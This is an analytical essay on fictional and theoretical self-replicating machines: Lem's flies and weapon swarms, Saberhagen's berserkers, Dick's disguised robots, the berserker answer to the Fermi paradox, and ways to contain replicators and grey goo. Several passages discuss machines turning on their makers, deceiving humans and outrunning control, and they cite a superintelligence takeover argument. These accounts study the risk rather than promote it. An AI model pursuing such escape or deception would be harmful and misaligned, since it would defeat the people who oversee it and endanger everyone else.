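Lem didn't believe that mindless machines must win. *Modele ewolucji u Lema* (Jarzębski, 2006) traces how Lem's view of evolution changed. In his first novels, history progresses towards reason and justice. In *Eden* (1959), astronauts visiting another planet give up trying to stop a massacre and leave, having found that societies don't all have to follow the same path towards reason. Yet in *Summa Technologiae*, a long work of speculation published in 1964, the year *The Invincible* came out as a book, Lem sketched a future in which biological evolution produces reason, reason moves from people into machines, and the machines grow until they use the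 matter of whole galaxies.

In the same year, Lem imagined machine evolution ending in a mind the size of a galaxy in one book and a cloud of flies in the other. The two books are consistent if the outcome depends on the surroundings. A passage of *Summa* that appears on Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* suggests how it might. Lem writes that where an environment is too turbulent for a society to control, intelligent beings might change themselves to suit it instead. An imaginary critic replies that this is no longer intelligence, since every species does the same as it evolves. The objection is reasonable and supports Lem's case, because in a world that nobody can control, ordinary adaptation may do most of what intelligence could do, with fewer resources.

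### "The Upside-Down Evolution": war automates instinct

Twenty years after the novel, Lem (1983) applied the idea to armies on Earth in *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, also known as "The Upside-Down Evolution". The essay is written as a summary of an imaginary military history published in 2105. Its main claim is that artificial intelligence became a power in the world precisely because it did not turn into a mechanical human mind.

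The argument starts from the rising price of aircraft and the falling price of control circuits. A First World War aeroplane cost about as much as a good car, and a comparable one in the Second World War cost as much as thirty. By 2000 a plane was expected to cost a billion dollars, and at that rate each superpower could afford no more than twenty-five new ones over the next eighty years. Meanwhile, control circuits became so cheap that a handful cost no more than a handful of corn. Generals will therefore buy swarms of small weapons, because they can afford only a few large ones but any number of control circuits.

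Those brains don't have to be good. Lem's historians reckon that 97.8 per cent of jobs never needed intelligence, only a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have. One kind of wasp, for example, paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, leaves the cricket outside while she checks that the burrow is dry and free of ants, then drags the cricket in and lays an egg on it. Lem adds that intelligence can do harm in battle, because a soldier wants to live, while a bee will die to defend the hive. He concludes that engineers should have built artificial instinct instead of artificial intelligence. Instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, which he takes as proof that it is easier to produce.

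The wasp is a less reassuring example than Lem suggests. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's cricket a little way off while she was inside her burrow. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check the burrow again. He did this some forty times, and she checked every time. Dick's delivery truck behaved similarly, unloading for as long as the men kept loading it. Instinct works well while conditions stay as they were when it evolved, but anyone who finds the right way to interfere can make the animal repeat the same behavior indefinitely.

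The order in which abilities evolved also doesn't determine what engineers will find easy. Programs now prove theorems and write essays, but nobody has built a machine that can live as a wasp does. Lem was right that much useful work doesn't require a human mind, though he seems to have been wrong about which abilities would be easy to engineer.

His argument about reliability holds up better. A large weapon has a great many parts that all have to work. Lem overstates the risk when he writes that a breakdown is certain if a system has a million parts and each fails one time in a million. The chance that every part works is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a breakdown is about 63 per cent. With five million parts it is more than 99 per cent. A swarm of a million units with the same failure rate will typically lose a unit or two and carry on.

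Lem also explains more fully than the novel does why bombs don't work on clouds of machines. A nuclear explosion tears a hole in the swarm, and more of the swarm flows in to fill it. The bomb also costs far more than what it destroys, and Lem compares using one to sending a warship to hunt leeches.

In the essay, Lem argues that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it. His example is the meteorite that ended the age of the dinosaurs. By his figures, there were about 750,000 species of insect before the impact and at least 700,000 shortly after. But he adds that small mammals also survived, spread into the space the reptiles had left, and eventually evolved into human beings. Small and simple creatures may therefore dominate for a while after a catastrophe and later lose that position, and the same could be true on Regis III.

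Unlike the flies, these swarms begin as human designs, and other machines later take over designing and testing them. Competition between countries takes the place of natural selection. Each government builds the next weapon for fear that another will build it first, and any treaty is out of date by the time they sign it. The governments lack the ability to stop that Jarzębski values so highly, whereas Horpach can order his ship to leave because no rival is waiting to take his place.

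### Crabs bred on purpose

A few years before *The Invincible*, the Soviet physicist and writer Anatoly Dneprov imagined somebody starting such an evolution deliberately. His story *Crabs on the Island* appeared in a Russian collection in 1959 (Schlock Value, *Crabs Take Over the Island*, 2021). A military engineer called Cookling lands on a small tropical island with his assistant Bud and ten crates, most of which hold bars and lumps of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days wheeling the metal around the island, leaving it in heaps and burying some. The last crate holds a mechanical crab that weighs ten pounds at most and has a small mirror on its back, which turns to follow the sun. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory.

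The crab builds another crab from the metal, and the two build more, each slightly different from its parent. When the loose metal runs out, the crabs start taking each other apart for materials, as Cookling intended. He wants a weapon that will eat an enemy's tanks and guns, and he expects the fighting to breed a better one than he could design. The survivors grow larger, and finally a giant crab kills Cookling for the metal in his false teeth.

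Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018), a note on a magazine that printed the story in 1968, says that the crab's military potential could in theory be unlimited, but that the engineer is out of his depth playing Mother Nature. He controls the conditions of the contest and mistakenly assumes that whatever wins it will be what he wants. The contest selects only crabs that are good at getting metal on that island, and by the end the nearest metal is in the engineer's mouth.

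Dneprov's crabs also complicate Hayles's explanation of the flies. They run on sunlight too, but selection makes them bigger, because metal is scarce and mostly inside other crabs, and a large crab can take it from a small one by force. Solar power gives small machines an advantage, but other pressures can outweigh it. Besides sunlight and time, Lem's outcome therefore needs a world where many easily made machines do better than a few strong ones, and no general rule guarantees that.

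### A special weapon and a reason to stay

A reader could reasonably suspect that Lem rigged the contest. He gave the flies a weapon that disables exactly what people depend on, and he gave the people reasons to stay within its reach, first a lost ship and then lost men. The flies might have been only a nuisance without that weapon, and the Invincible could have left much sooner if no men had been missing.

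The weapon is physically implausible. MRI scanners place patients in magnetic fields tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's without erasing their memories. A rapidly changing field can disturb a brain more than a steady one, but a field that erases a lifetime of memories and leaves the victim breathing seems to be a plot convenience.

The flies' weapon makes more sense as a product of evolution. For most of their history, their serious rivals were other machines, so a way of knocking out electronic brains would have been useful. Human brains also run on electrical signals, so the weapon harms the crew even though it evolved against something else. Real organisms without brains have harmed people just as effectively by other means. In the 1880s, yellow fever and malaria killed thousands of workers and helped to ruin the French attempt to dig the Panama Canal. Selection tends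 to produce special weapons given enough time, so it is plausible that Lem's machines have one. The more demanding assumption is that they evolved for millions of years without interference.

The objection about staying is harder to answer. The flies don't leave Regis III or chase anybody who does. *The Invincible* shows mindless machines holding a world against visitors who have somewhere else to go, which is much easier than taking a world from people who live there. The novel's only example of such a takeover is the death of the land animals, which had no technology. It happens before the story begins, and the account of it is Lauda's reconstruction.

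Inhabitants couldn't fly away as Horpach does, but they would have whole industries and perhaps generations to study the swarm, while he has one ship and a short stay. The Americans who finished the Panama Canal in 1914 had learned that mosquitoes carried malaria and yellow fever, and they drained or oiled the pools where the insects bred. Rohan knows far less about the flies, but enough to get through the canyon and back.

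## Saberhagen's Berserkers: a fixed hostile purpose and ordinary cunning are enough

The flies on Regis III leave a crew alone once it goes home, but Fred Saberhagen's berserkers, which are life-destroying warships, would follow it. They plan and deceive about as well as the people they hunt, and Saberhagen's position is that they don't need to do better. A berserker never tires, loses interest or accepts a bribe, and the machines build replacements for those that people destroy.

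Because berserkers can build replacements, people could fight well and still lose the war. Suppose that each berserker builds one more every century and that people destroy 40 per cent of the total in the same time. A hundred machines become two hundred and 120 of them survive, so the fleet grows by a fifth each century and about sixfold in a thousand years. If people destroy 60 per cent instead, only 80 survive, and after a thousand years about a tenth of the fleet is left. At this rate of building, people have to destroy half the machines every century just to hold the numbers steady. Defeat is also worse for people, who may lose everyone on a planet, than for the machines, which can rebuild a lost ship.

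### The Builders' exemption

The berserkers date from a war between two alien species, fought while people on Earth were still making stone tools. One side, the Builders, made the machines to exterminate the other, the Red Race. The berserkers exterminated the Red Race and then the Builders. Either the Builders never properly exempted themselves, or a malfunction removed the exemption.

Dick's Institute lost the means of changing the order it had given its machines. The Builders' order had lost, or never had, a clause exempting the Builders themselves. A machine can fairly easily apply an order to destroy all life, but an exemption is harder because the machine has to correctly tell its makers from everyone else for as long as it lasts, and if it fails badly enough, nobody will be left to correct it.

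In the series as a whole, automated bases, some as big as asteroids, repair damaged berserkers and build new ones, from planet-killing ships down to machines the size of a person. The first story doesn't mention these bases. Saberhagen thought up the berserker on the spur of the moment because he needed an enemy for a puzzle story, and worked out the possibilities later. The idea had a close precedent in Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers*. Sturgeon's invading spaceship is also a relic of a long-past interstellar war, programmed to wipe out organic life.

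### Choosing by radioactive decay

The first story, *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), originally appeared as "Fortress Ship". Its characters believe that a berserker picks its battle plans by the random decay of atoms in a block of long-lived isotope deep inside it. The berserker's makers wanted a random factor to let loose in enemy territory, one that no opposing brain, human or electronic, could predict.

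Physicists can calculate how many atoms in such a block will decay in the next hour on average, but not when any particular atom will. A machine could use this as a fair coin. It would watch a small sample for long enough that the chance of seeing no decay is one half, then follow one plan if it saw none and another if it saw any. With a long-lived isotope, the decay rate hardly changes over thousands of years, so the coin stays fair. Enemies who captured a berserker and read its whole program still couldn't predict its next move.

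Game theorists illustrate the advantage with a game called matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. One wins if the pennies match, the other if they differ. Suppose a berserker can attack either of two planets and the defending fleet can guard only one. The fleet wins if it guards the planet under attack, and otherwise the berserker wins.

A clever admiral can learn any pattern the berserker follows and beat it every time, but cleverness is useless if the berserker chooses between two planets by tossing a fair coin. If the fleet guards the first planet with probability *q*, its chance of meeting the berserker is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is ½ whatever *q* is. Choosing at random in this way is a mixed strategy, which the political scientist Branislav Slantchev teaches to students of international crises in *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014).

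The coin protects the berserker from a better mind without giving it one. Its chance is also stuck at one half against a fool, whom a thinking opponent would beat more often. And a fair coin is the right choice only when the two targets are equally valuable. Suppose that three billion people live on the first planet and one billion on the second, and that the berserker wants to kill as many as it can:

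| | Fleet guards the larger planet | Fleet guards the smaller planet |
|---|---|---|
| Berserker attacks the larger planet | 0 killed | 3 billion killed |
| Berserker attacks the smaller planet | 1 billion killed | 0 killed |

If the berserker picks its target with a fair coin, the fleet should always guard the larger planet, which holds the average loss to half a billion people. The berserker does better by attacking the larger planet only one time in four. It then kills 750 million people on average whether the fleet guards the larger planet (¾ × 1 billion) or the smaller one (¼ × 3 billion). Those odds have to be calculated, which the isotope can't do. The Builders could have calculated them in advance for situations they foresaw, but in any other situation the machine has to do it itself.

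Choosing at random does harm when one option is better whatever the enemy does. In the story, the berserker disables a pilot's mind but doesn't attack him, though an attack would certainly have succeeded. Saberhagen leaves open whether a trick fooled it or it was avoiding predictability "at almost any cost". He calls the machine "half genius, half idiot". If the second explanation is right, it was an idiot because it followed a good rule, to be unpredictable, when doing so was no use.

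### A game of checkers with nobody playing

The story takes place half a light year from a sun whose planets have defenceless colonies. The berserker is an ancient ruin of metal almost as wide as New Jersey, with holes the size of Manhattan, and it has already turned the surface of one planet into dust and steam. People have learned that it takes three ships attacking together to destroy such a machine. Two have arrived, the *Foxglove* with a crew of two and Del Murray's one-man fighter. The third is eight hours away. Until it arrives, the crews have to stay alive and keep their ships close enough to stop the berserker from jumping towards the colonies.

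The berserker's best weapon is a beam that takes away the ability to plan or predict from any brain, human or electronic, and leaves the victim unaware that anything is wrong. It can run the beam for about two hours and must then switch it off for the same length of time. Del's computers can't help him against the beam, so his only assistant is Newton, an alien animal that resembles a large dog with an ape's forelegs. Newton follows instructions faithfully but can't learn or create anything abstract. During the first attack, Newton straps Del into his chair and works the controls in a memorised sequence, so that the ship still seems to have a pilot.

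The berserker then speaks to Del by radio, in a voice pieced together from recordings of prisoners, and proposes a simplified game of checkers on a small board. The berserker will always move first. If Del plays well enough, it will not kill him right away. Within about three seconds, the *Foxglove*'s commander realizes that the berserker is using the game to check Del's brain continuously while it turns up the beam. It will attack once his play shows that the beam is working.

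The test is clever because Del can answer radio messages with a tape of vaguely aggressive remarks, but no tape can play checkers. He first plans to analyse the whole game and give Newton a card for every position, with an arrow showing the best move. Then he realises, as the commander already has, that perfect play from the first game would give Newton away. A person makes mistakes, tries something else and improves with practice, while a player who follows cards always makes the same move in the same position.

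Del solves the problem with a couple of hundred tiny boxes of coloured beads, trade goods that Newton likes to play with.

1. On each box Del pastes a diagram of one position that Newton could face, with an arrow of a different colour for each possible move. The box holds six beads of each of those colours.
2. On his turn, Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking and makes the move that the arrow of that colour shows.
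3. He keeps the bead out of the box until the game ends.
4. If the scoreboard shows a loss, he throws away every bead he drew in that game.

Suppose a box has two arrows, a blue one that can lead to a draw and an orange one that always leads to a loss. At first Newton draws orange half the time. Whenever he does, he loses the game and throws that bead away. The chance of drawing orange falls to 5 in 11 after one such loss, 3 in 9 after three, and zero after six. Newton also throws away some blue beads, because he may make a good move early in the game and lose through a bad one later. But as the bad moves are removed from the later boxes, blue beads lead to fewer losses. Starting with six beads of each colour makes it less likely that the early defeats will remove all the good moves.

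Del's side loses the first four games, though not always with the same moves, and then draws the fifth. The losses become rarer until every game is a draw. The berserker tries different beam settings at high power and finds no sign that the beam works. When the third ship arrives, the berserker has to switch the beam off and fight. Newton frees Del, who fires his missiles.

The method is sound, but Saberhagen made the boxes learn too fast. He describes only seven defeats. Newton has to lose six games to remove one colour from one box, and he draws from only one box per turn, so seven defeats could eliminate at most one bad move at each stage of the game. Real boxes would probably need many more games, or fewer beads.

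Neither Newton nor the boxes understand checkers. Del did the thinking beforehand by analysing the game and choosing the rule for throwing beads away. The berserker loses because it takes learning as proof of a working mind.

Del's trick also partly supports Saberhagen's position. If a few hundred boxes can pass for a competent pilot, procedures the Builders installed might explain much of what looks like generalship in a berserker. But the Builders never met a human or saw a checkerboard, so the machine must have adapted the game and devised the test itself.

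"Ordinary cunning" describes the berserker in the first story better than superhuman intelligence does, since an officer sees through its plan almost at once and a pilot defeats it with beads. However, the publisher's description of Saberhagen's *The Early Tales* gives the berserkers "self-aware computers more intelligent than any human". If that is right, their victories are not examples of domination without superior minds, but the description is advertising copy and so weaker evidence than the story.

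### Collaborators and impostors

Dark Worlds Quarterly describes the first story as a minor puzzle and says the series really begins with the second, "Goodlife" (December 1963). "Goodlife" is the berserkers' word for people who serve them, and also the main character's name. A berserker has kept him alive since he was a small child and taught him to hate humans. It then captures a man and a woman. Goodlife is drawn to them, while the male captive, Hemphill, looks for a way to blow up the machine.

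Collaborators strengthen Saberhagen's case, because a machine that can recruit people can use their cleverness instead of matching it. A collaborator knows what will deceive other people and can go where they would shoot a machine on sight. In return, the berserkers can offer only a little more time, since they mean to kill everyone, collaborators included. That may be enough for a prisoner who otherwise expects to die today, even though each such bargain makes everyone else's position worse. The arrangement's weakness is that the helpers remain human. The berserker in "Goodlife" had controlled everything its servant ever learned, yet two strangers still unsettled him.

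Philip K. Dick had already imagined machines that exploit human sympathy without any human help. In "Second Variety" (1953), published two years before "Autofac", the United Nations side is losing a nuclear war against Russia and builds small bladed robots called claws. The claws kill anyone who isn't wearing a protective tab on the wrist. Automatic underground factories make and repair them, and begin to redesign them without supervision. The new types look like people. One is a wounded soldier who begs for help, and another is a small boy clutching a teddy bear. Soldiers take the boy into their bunker, and he lets in others like him.

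The claws' strategy is no better than the soldiers', but they win because they have found something that soldiers won't shoot. The exemption also fails. When Major Hendricks, a UN officer, returns from the Russian lines, the machines have taken his own side's bunker, just as the berserkers turned on the Builders. He trusts a woman called Tasso, who has destroyed a disguised robot with a special bomb, and he lets her take the only rocket to the UN base on the Moon. Then he sees several identical Tassos walking towards him. His one consolation is that the machines must have designed her bomb to destroy other machines, so they have begun to prepare for war among themselves.

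Most berserkers cooperate, partly because their purpose is fixed. Machines built only to end all life have little to fight over while any life remains. The claws' factories, by contrast, keep changing their designs, and the different types become rivals. Saberhagen's position therefore depends on the berserkers copying their purpose as accurately as they copy their guns.

### Why the berserkers usually lose

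People defeat berserkers in story after story, which is a problem for the claim that a fixed purpose and ordinary cunning are enough. The usual explanation within the series is that the apparent weaknesses and inconsistencies of living things turn out to be strengths, as with Newton's devotion and Goodlife's confused feelings. The victories are poor evidence for this idea, because Saberhagen decides who wins.

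The machines' fixed purpose gives people a more believable advantage. Because of the isotope, people can't predict when a berserker will attack or which ship it will choose, but everyone knows it is trying to reach the colonies, so Del and the crew of the *Foxglove* know where to position themselves. People can also set traps, because a berserker will never pass up a target as not worth the effort.

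The first victory is over a berserker that centuries of damage have weakened and perhaps made wary. Saberhagen writes that a thousand years earlier the same machine would easily have swept such ships aside. Beating it is very different from beating a fleet that renews itself in factories the size of asteroids. In "Stone Place" (1965), in the issue of *If* reproduced by Galactic Journey, people do attack a fleet of about two hundred berserkers. They first need a large fleet of their own, and quarrels between human factions hamper them throughout the series.

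The berserkers also lose because a series needs characters who survive into the next story, and no one survives on a planet that loses to a berserker. Writers who borrowed the idea for a single book could let the machines win. SF Encyclopedia counts Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), in which deceptive machines attack and destroy the Earth, among the series' descendants.

Even in Saberhagen's version, the berserkers have destroyed the Red Race, the Builders, other species and billions of people. Humans are the only species aggressive enough to fight them effectively. The berserkers' defeats show that such machines can be beaten, but they still look dangerous.

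A better objection is that much of the berserkers' success comes from their weapons. One berserker can kill a planet in two days, using technology from the Builders that no human society can match. Ordinary cunning is enough for a machine that begins the war with such a lead. If the berserkers had to invent their own weapons with minds no better than ours, they would be far easier to stop, and their initial lead would shrink as people learned from the wrecks.

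### The silent galaxy

Astronomers have taken the idea seriously as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when they seem to have had so many chances to arise. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) points out that if intelligent life arose on only one world in a billion, this galaxy would still have hundreds of intelligent species.

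The physicist and novelist David Brin reviewed the proposed answers in *The 'Great Silence'* (Brin, 1983). He started from the Drake equation, which estimates how many technological civilisations exist at one time:

*E* = *R* × *f*<sub>g</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub> × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub> × *L*

*R* is the rate at which stars form, *f*<sub>g</sub> the fraction that are stable and have planets, and *n*<sub>e</sub> the number of suitable planets for each such star. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. *L* is how long a technological civilisation lasts. Brin added terms for how far each civilisation spreads, since one that settles many systems is much easier to meet.

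He listed "deadly probes" among the things that could shorten *L*. These are self-reproducing machines that a paranoid or xenophobic species sends out to destroy others. If one technological civilisation arises every century and each lasts a million years, about 10,000 should exist at any time. That number should fall to about one if probes destroy each civilisation within a hundred years of its first radio signals.

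Brin thought the idea consistent with all the known facts. It also has an advantage over many competing explanations, because only one species needs to release deadly probes. If other species are instead staying at home by preference, nearly all of them must keep that preference for millions of years. Brin's working assumption was that diversity prevails unless something enforces conformity, as the probes would. He suggested supposing that one species in 10,000 is hostile enough to release them. *Xenology* (Brin) names Saberhagen's berserkers as the model and adds that a civilisation might release such machines by accident. Others have since called this the berserker hypothesis.

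The probes would have to travel, copy themselves, listen for radio and attack, none of which would need a superior mind. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a probe that needs only basic AI. Its reproducing part weighs 500 tons and takes 500 years to make a copy. If every probe made one copy every 500 years, one probe would have more descendants than the galaxy has stars after 38 doublings, or 19,000 years. Travel would take far longer than copying.

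The same calculation leads to the main objection, that the machines should already be here. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that colonising the galaxy's disc would take between 50 million and a billion years, even with fairly slow ships. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within two billion years. The Earth is four and a half billion years old and has had life for most of that time, so a berserker of Saberhagen's kind, which destroys all life and not just technology, would have had ample time to sterilise it.

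*Eternity in six hours* strengthens the objection by including other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a reproducing payload could weigh as little as 30 grams and that about six hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to begin colonising the whole reachable universe. They calculate that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. Including those galaxies increases the number of species that might have built berserkers, and so the number of berserkers that ought to have arrived. Their conference poster *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) addresses deadly probes directly, as a problem in game theory.

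A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the probes ignore bacteria and dinosaurs and attack only when they detect radio signals. People have been sending out strong signals for about ninety years. If the nearest listening probe is *d* light years away, the signals take *d* years to reach it, and at half the speed of light the probe takes another 2*d* years to get here. Any probe within 30 light years that set out at once would therefore have arrived already. Several hundred stars lie within that distance, so our survival is evidence against a fast probe at every star. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the probes had come, nobody would be alive to consider it.

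If the probes are farther apart or slower, they may still be on their way, but each new civilisation then has more time to spread. Brin considers starships that travel at up to a tenth of the speed of light and make hops of up to about 16 light years, so a civilisation could reach a neighbouring star in about 160 years. The hypothesis requires machines slow enough that people are still alive after ninety years of broadcasting, yet fast enough to catch every other species before it settles too many stars to destroy. Berserkers could satisfy both conditions, and Brin notes that cautious species might also be keeping quiet for fear of them. But the silence is just as easy to explain if intelligent life is very rare.

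Brin found the idea depressing. In the closing passage that Science Frontiers quotes, he offers a kinder possibility, that the galaxy is quiet like a nursery, because older species have learned to speak softly near a sleeping child.

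## The case that replicators without superior minds can be contained

Dick, Lem and Saberhagen all leave out some of the difficulties of self-copying. A real replicator has to find materials and energy, and people can usually see it doing so. Defenders of containment think this gives people a chance to contain it, because a replicator without a superior mind will go on behaving as before while people cut off its supplies.

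The stories give this view some support. O'Neill's heap of tungsten and Rohan's walk through the canyon both work only because the machines can't guess what people intend.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that intelligence is the deciding power. They describe it as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards a chosen outcome. People are weaker than many animals, but they can predict and steer in almost any field, which is why they progressed from spears to nuclear weapons and chimpanzees did not. A machine much better than people at both could start with very little. If it lacked a laboratory, it could pay, persuade or trick someone who had one.

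The book is about superintelligence, but its argument suggests why mindless machines might be easier to handle. A shortage of supplies can stop a mindless replicator for good, whereas a clever machine would try to solve the shortage. The book doesn't claim that mindless machines are harmless.

The comparison with chimpanzees is selective, though. People have had much less success against small things that breed quickly, such as rats, mosquitoes and bacteria. The smallpox virus has no brain, and it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. People eradicated it by 1980, partly by vaccinating everyone around each outbreak until the virus had nobody left to infect. This was containment as its defenders describe it, but it came nearly two centuries after the first vaccine, and people have not yet eradicated any other human disease.

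### Growth with and without imports

Suppose that a factory weighs 100 tons and builds a complete copy of itself every year, and that every copy does the same. After *n* years the factories weigh 100 × 2ⁿ tons. Shortly after the thirty-third year they pass a trillion tons, about the weight of all the buildings, roads and machines now on Earth.

The result changes completely if the factory can't make all of itself. Engineers call the share that it can supply its closure. Suppose that closure is 96 per cent by weight and that people will sell the factories only 10 tons of the missing parts a year. New construction then can't exceed 10 ÷ 0.04 = 250 tons a year. Doubling takes 4 tons of imports in the first year and 8 in the second, so the limit makes no difference at first. In the third year it would take 16 tons, and from then on growth is linear:

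| After | Total weight if the factories import nothing | Total weight if they import 4%, at most 10 tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 400 tons | 400 tons |
| 3 years | 800 tons | 650 tons |
| 10 years | 102,400 tons | 2,400 tons |
| 33 years | 859 billion tons | 8,150 tons |

Better closure raises the limit without removing it. At 99 per cent, the same 10 tons allow 1,000 tons of growth a year, and at 99.9 per cent they allow 10,000, but the growth is still linear. Only a replicator that needs no scarce import can keep doubling, until it runs out of room or raw materials.

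Dick's factories reach this limit late in their history. Closure depends on a machine's surroundings as well as its design, and once the local ore is gone, a factory that used to supply itself needs tungsten from elsewhere. O'Neill's plan is a good example of containing replicators by identifying a scarce material they must import.

"Autofac" is a less encouraging example of relying on shortages alone. By the time the factories run short of tungsten, they have also used up minerals that the survivors need. A limit on materials eventually stops a replicator, but may not do so early enough to help people who depend on the same materials.

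### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at Santa Clara University studied whether engineers could build a factory that copies itself. Freitas and Gilbreath published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where it would use local resources and established methods of processing materials.

In Freitas and Zachary's (1981) design for the factory, robots level the ground and melt lunar soil with concentrated sunlight to make paving slabs. Other robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements. One part of the factory turns these into components, another assembles the components into machines, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power. The seed covers a circle 120 metres wide and takes a year to set up. After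 that, it makes 100 tons of its own parts a year. A description of the whole system takes about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would now fit on a cheap memory stick.

The 100 tons and one year were trial values, and Freitas and Zachary call their numbers crude. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly 100 tons. Earlier estimates ran from 15 to 107 tons for factories that copied only part of themselves, and one design for an interstellar mission came to 433 tons. The seed couldn't be much smaller, because some of its equipment, such as the plant that dissolves soil in acid, doesn't work well below about a ton.

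If all the finished machines help to build the next one, growth is faster than simple doubling. Freitas and Zachary calculate that output would reach about a million tons a year in ten years and more than four billion in eighteen, roughly humanity's entire industrial output at the time. They also report the objection that a factory surrounded by its own copies has no room to build more, so only those at the edge can expand, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. They answer that roads and supply lines through the complex could keep the inner factories useful.

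Closure was the harder problem. Suppose an engineer lists every part in the factory, then adds the machines needed to make those parts, then the parts of those machines, and so on. Let λ be the average number of new parts that each part adds to the list. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't be built. If λ is less than 1, a list that starts with *N* parts ends with *N* ÷ (1 − λ). At λ = 0.9, the engineer has to design ten times as many parts as he started with. The factory must also make enough of each part, fast enough, and it needs its own materials, energy and control system.

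Freitas and Zachary cite estimates of 90 to 96 per cent closure, but these come from studies of space factories that would not copy themselves. The missing 4 to 10 per cent consists of "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. A 100-ton factory with 90 per cent closure would need 10 tons of them for every copy. This would help anyone trying to contain such a factory, because only a few plants make the most advanced chips, and somebody could guard them.

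Engineers can deliberately leave gaps in closure, and Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to do it. In a "broadcast architecture", the machines store no complete instructions for copying and must receive them from a transmitter, so copying stops when somebody turns the transmitter off. In a "vitamin architecture", the machines need a material that they can't find or make. Freitas and Merkle think such designs make copying almost impossible outside a highly artificial setting.

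These precautions protect people only if the machines' builders want them. Dick's Institute had to supply a country at war, and an enemy could have jammed a transmitter. Dneprov's engineer was trying to breed a weapon and would have regarded a missing vitamin as a defect.

The lunar factory is still a proposal. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University in Canada, calls nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue. A 2024 conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, suggests landing a 10-ton seed that would grow to 100 tons before copying itself. It claims that technology has advanced a great deal since 1980, but nobody has yet built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw soil. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that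 the Carleton engineer Alex Ellery has also studied how limits inspired by biology could prevent runaway growth in self-copying space probes.

### Grey goo and its waste heat

A much smaller replicator might avoid some of these difficulties. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of bacteria or smaller that build things by putting molecules in place. He warned that assemblers able to live in the wild could outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This danger became known as the grey goo problem.

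Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast replicators could eat the biosphere, a process he calls "ecophagy". He assumes a replicator of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed its descendants, they could use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours.

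Travel time and scarce materials would slow the spread of replicators. Those drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, though only six hours from ten thousand. The designs that Freitas examined contain up to 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as the human body, so the machines might spend most of their time looking for sulphur.

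Heat imposes a stricter limit. Freitas estimates that building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 million joules, and that all life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The last stage of converting the biosphere would therefore release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. At 4°C above its normal temperature, it would lose about 10¹⁶ extra joules a second:

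5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ joules per second = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Freitas chose 4°C because it is roughly the warming that climate scientists would notice at once. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and be detected sooner. To finish the last stage in twelve days, they would have to raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which would also cook the material they feed on. Slower replicators could stay cooler, but people would have years to find them by taking samples.

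Freitas's calculation depends on the machines turning everything they attack into more machines. Peter McCluskey objects that they could do as much harm while producing less heat. They might convert a tenth of the living matter around them and cut up or store the rest. The destruction could then spread about ten times as fast, shortening the time from 20 months to two. He sees no reason to think that this is the worst they could do. His objection doesn't refute the heat limit, but it shows that killing the biosphere could take much less time than Freitas calculated for converting it.

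In one of the difficult cases Freitas examines, airborne machines live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and multiply until they block out the sun. A 1 per cent drop in sunlight would be detectable, but complete darkness would follow only about three and a half hours later. He proposes dropping fine nets from a million sites, roughly one for every town, with 88 kilograms of defensive machines at each. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. The shortage of sunlight would stop the airborne machines from multiplying exponentially, so the defensive machines could catch up, but the world would be dark while they did.

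In another case, an attacker builds up a hidden population of machines, then switches them from copying to destroying. Defenders have the advantage while the machines are copying, because wrecking a complicated machine takes less effort than making one. If a defensive machine can disable a replicator in 10 seconds and a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, defensive machines with a tenth of the replicators' total mass can keep the number of replicators steady. Once the destruction begins, only defences already in place are fully effective.

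Freitas's conclusion is conditional, because he says that the most important limit on such machines is "our determination and readiness to stop them". He recommended infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, a long research programme on defences, and a moratorium on building foraging replicators. In their book, Freitas and Merkle conclude that countermeasures should be feasible but will take significant effort. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* that a planetary shield of nanomachines could malfunction and attack the biosphere. His worry is reasonable, since a shield would be another enormous population of small machines in the wild, even if they didn't copy themselves.

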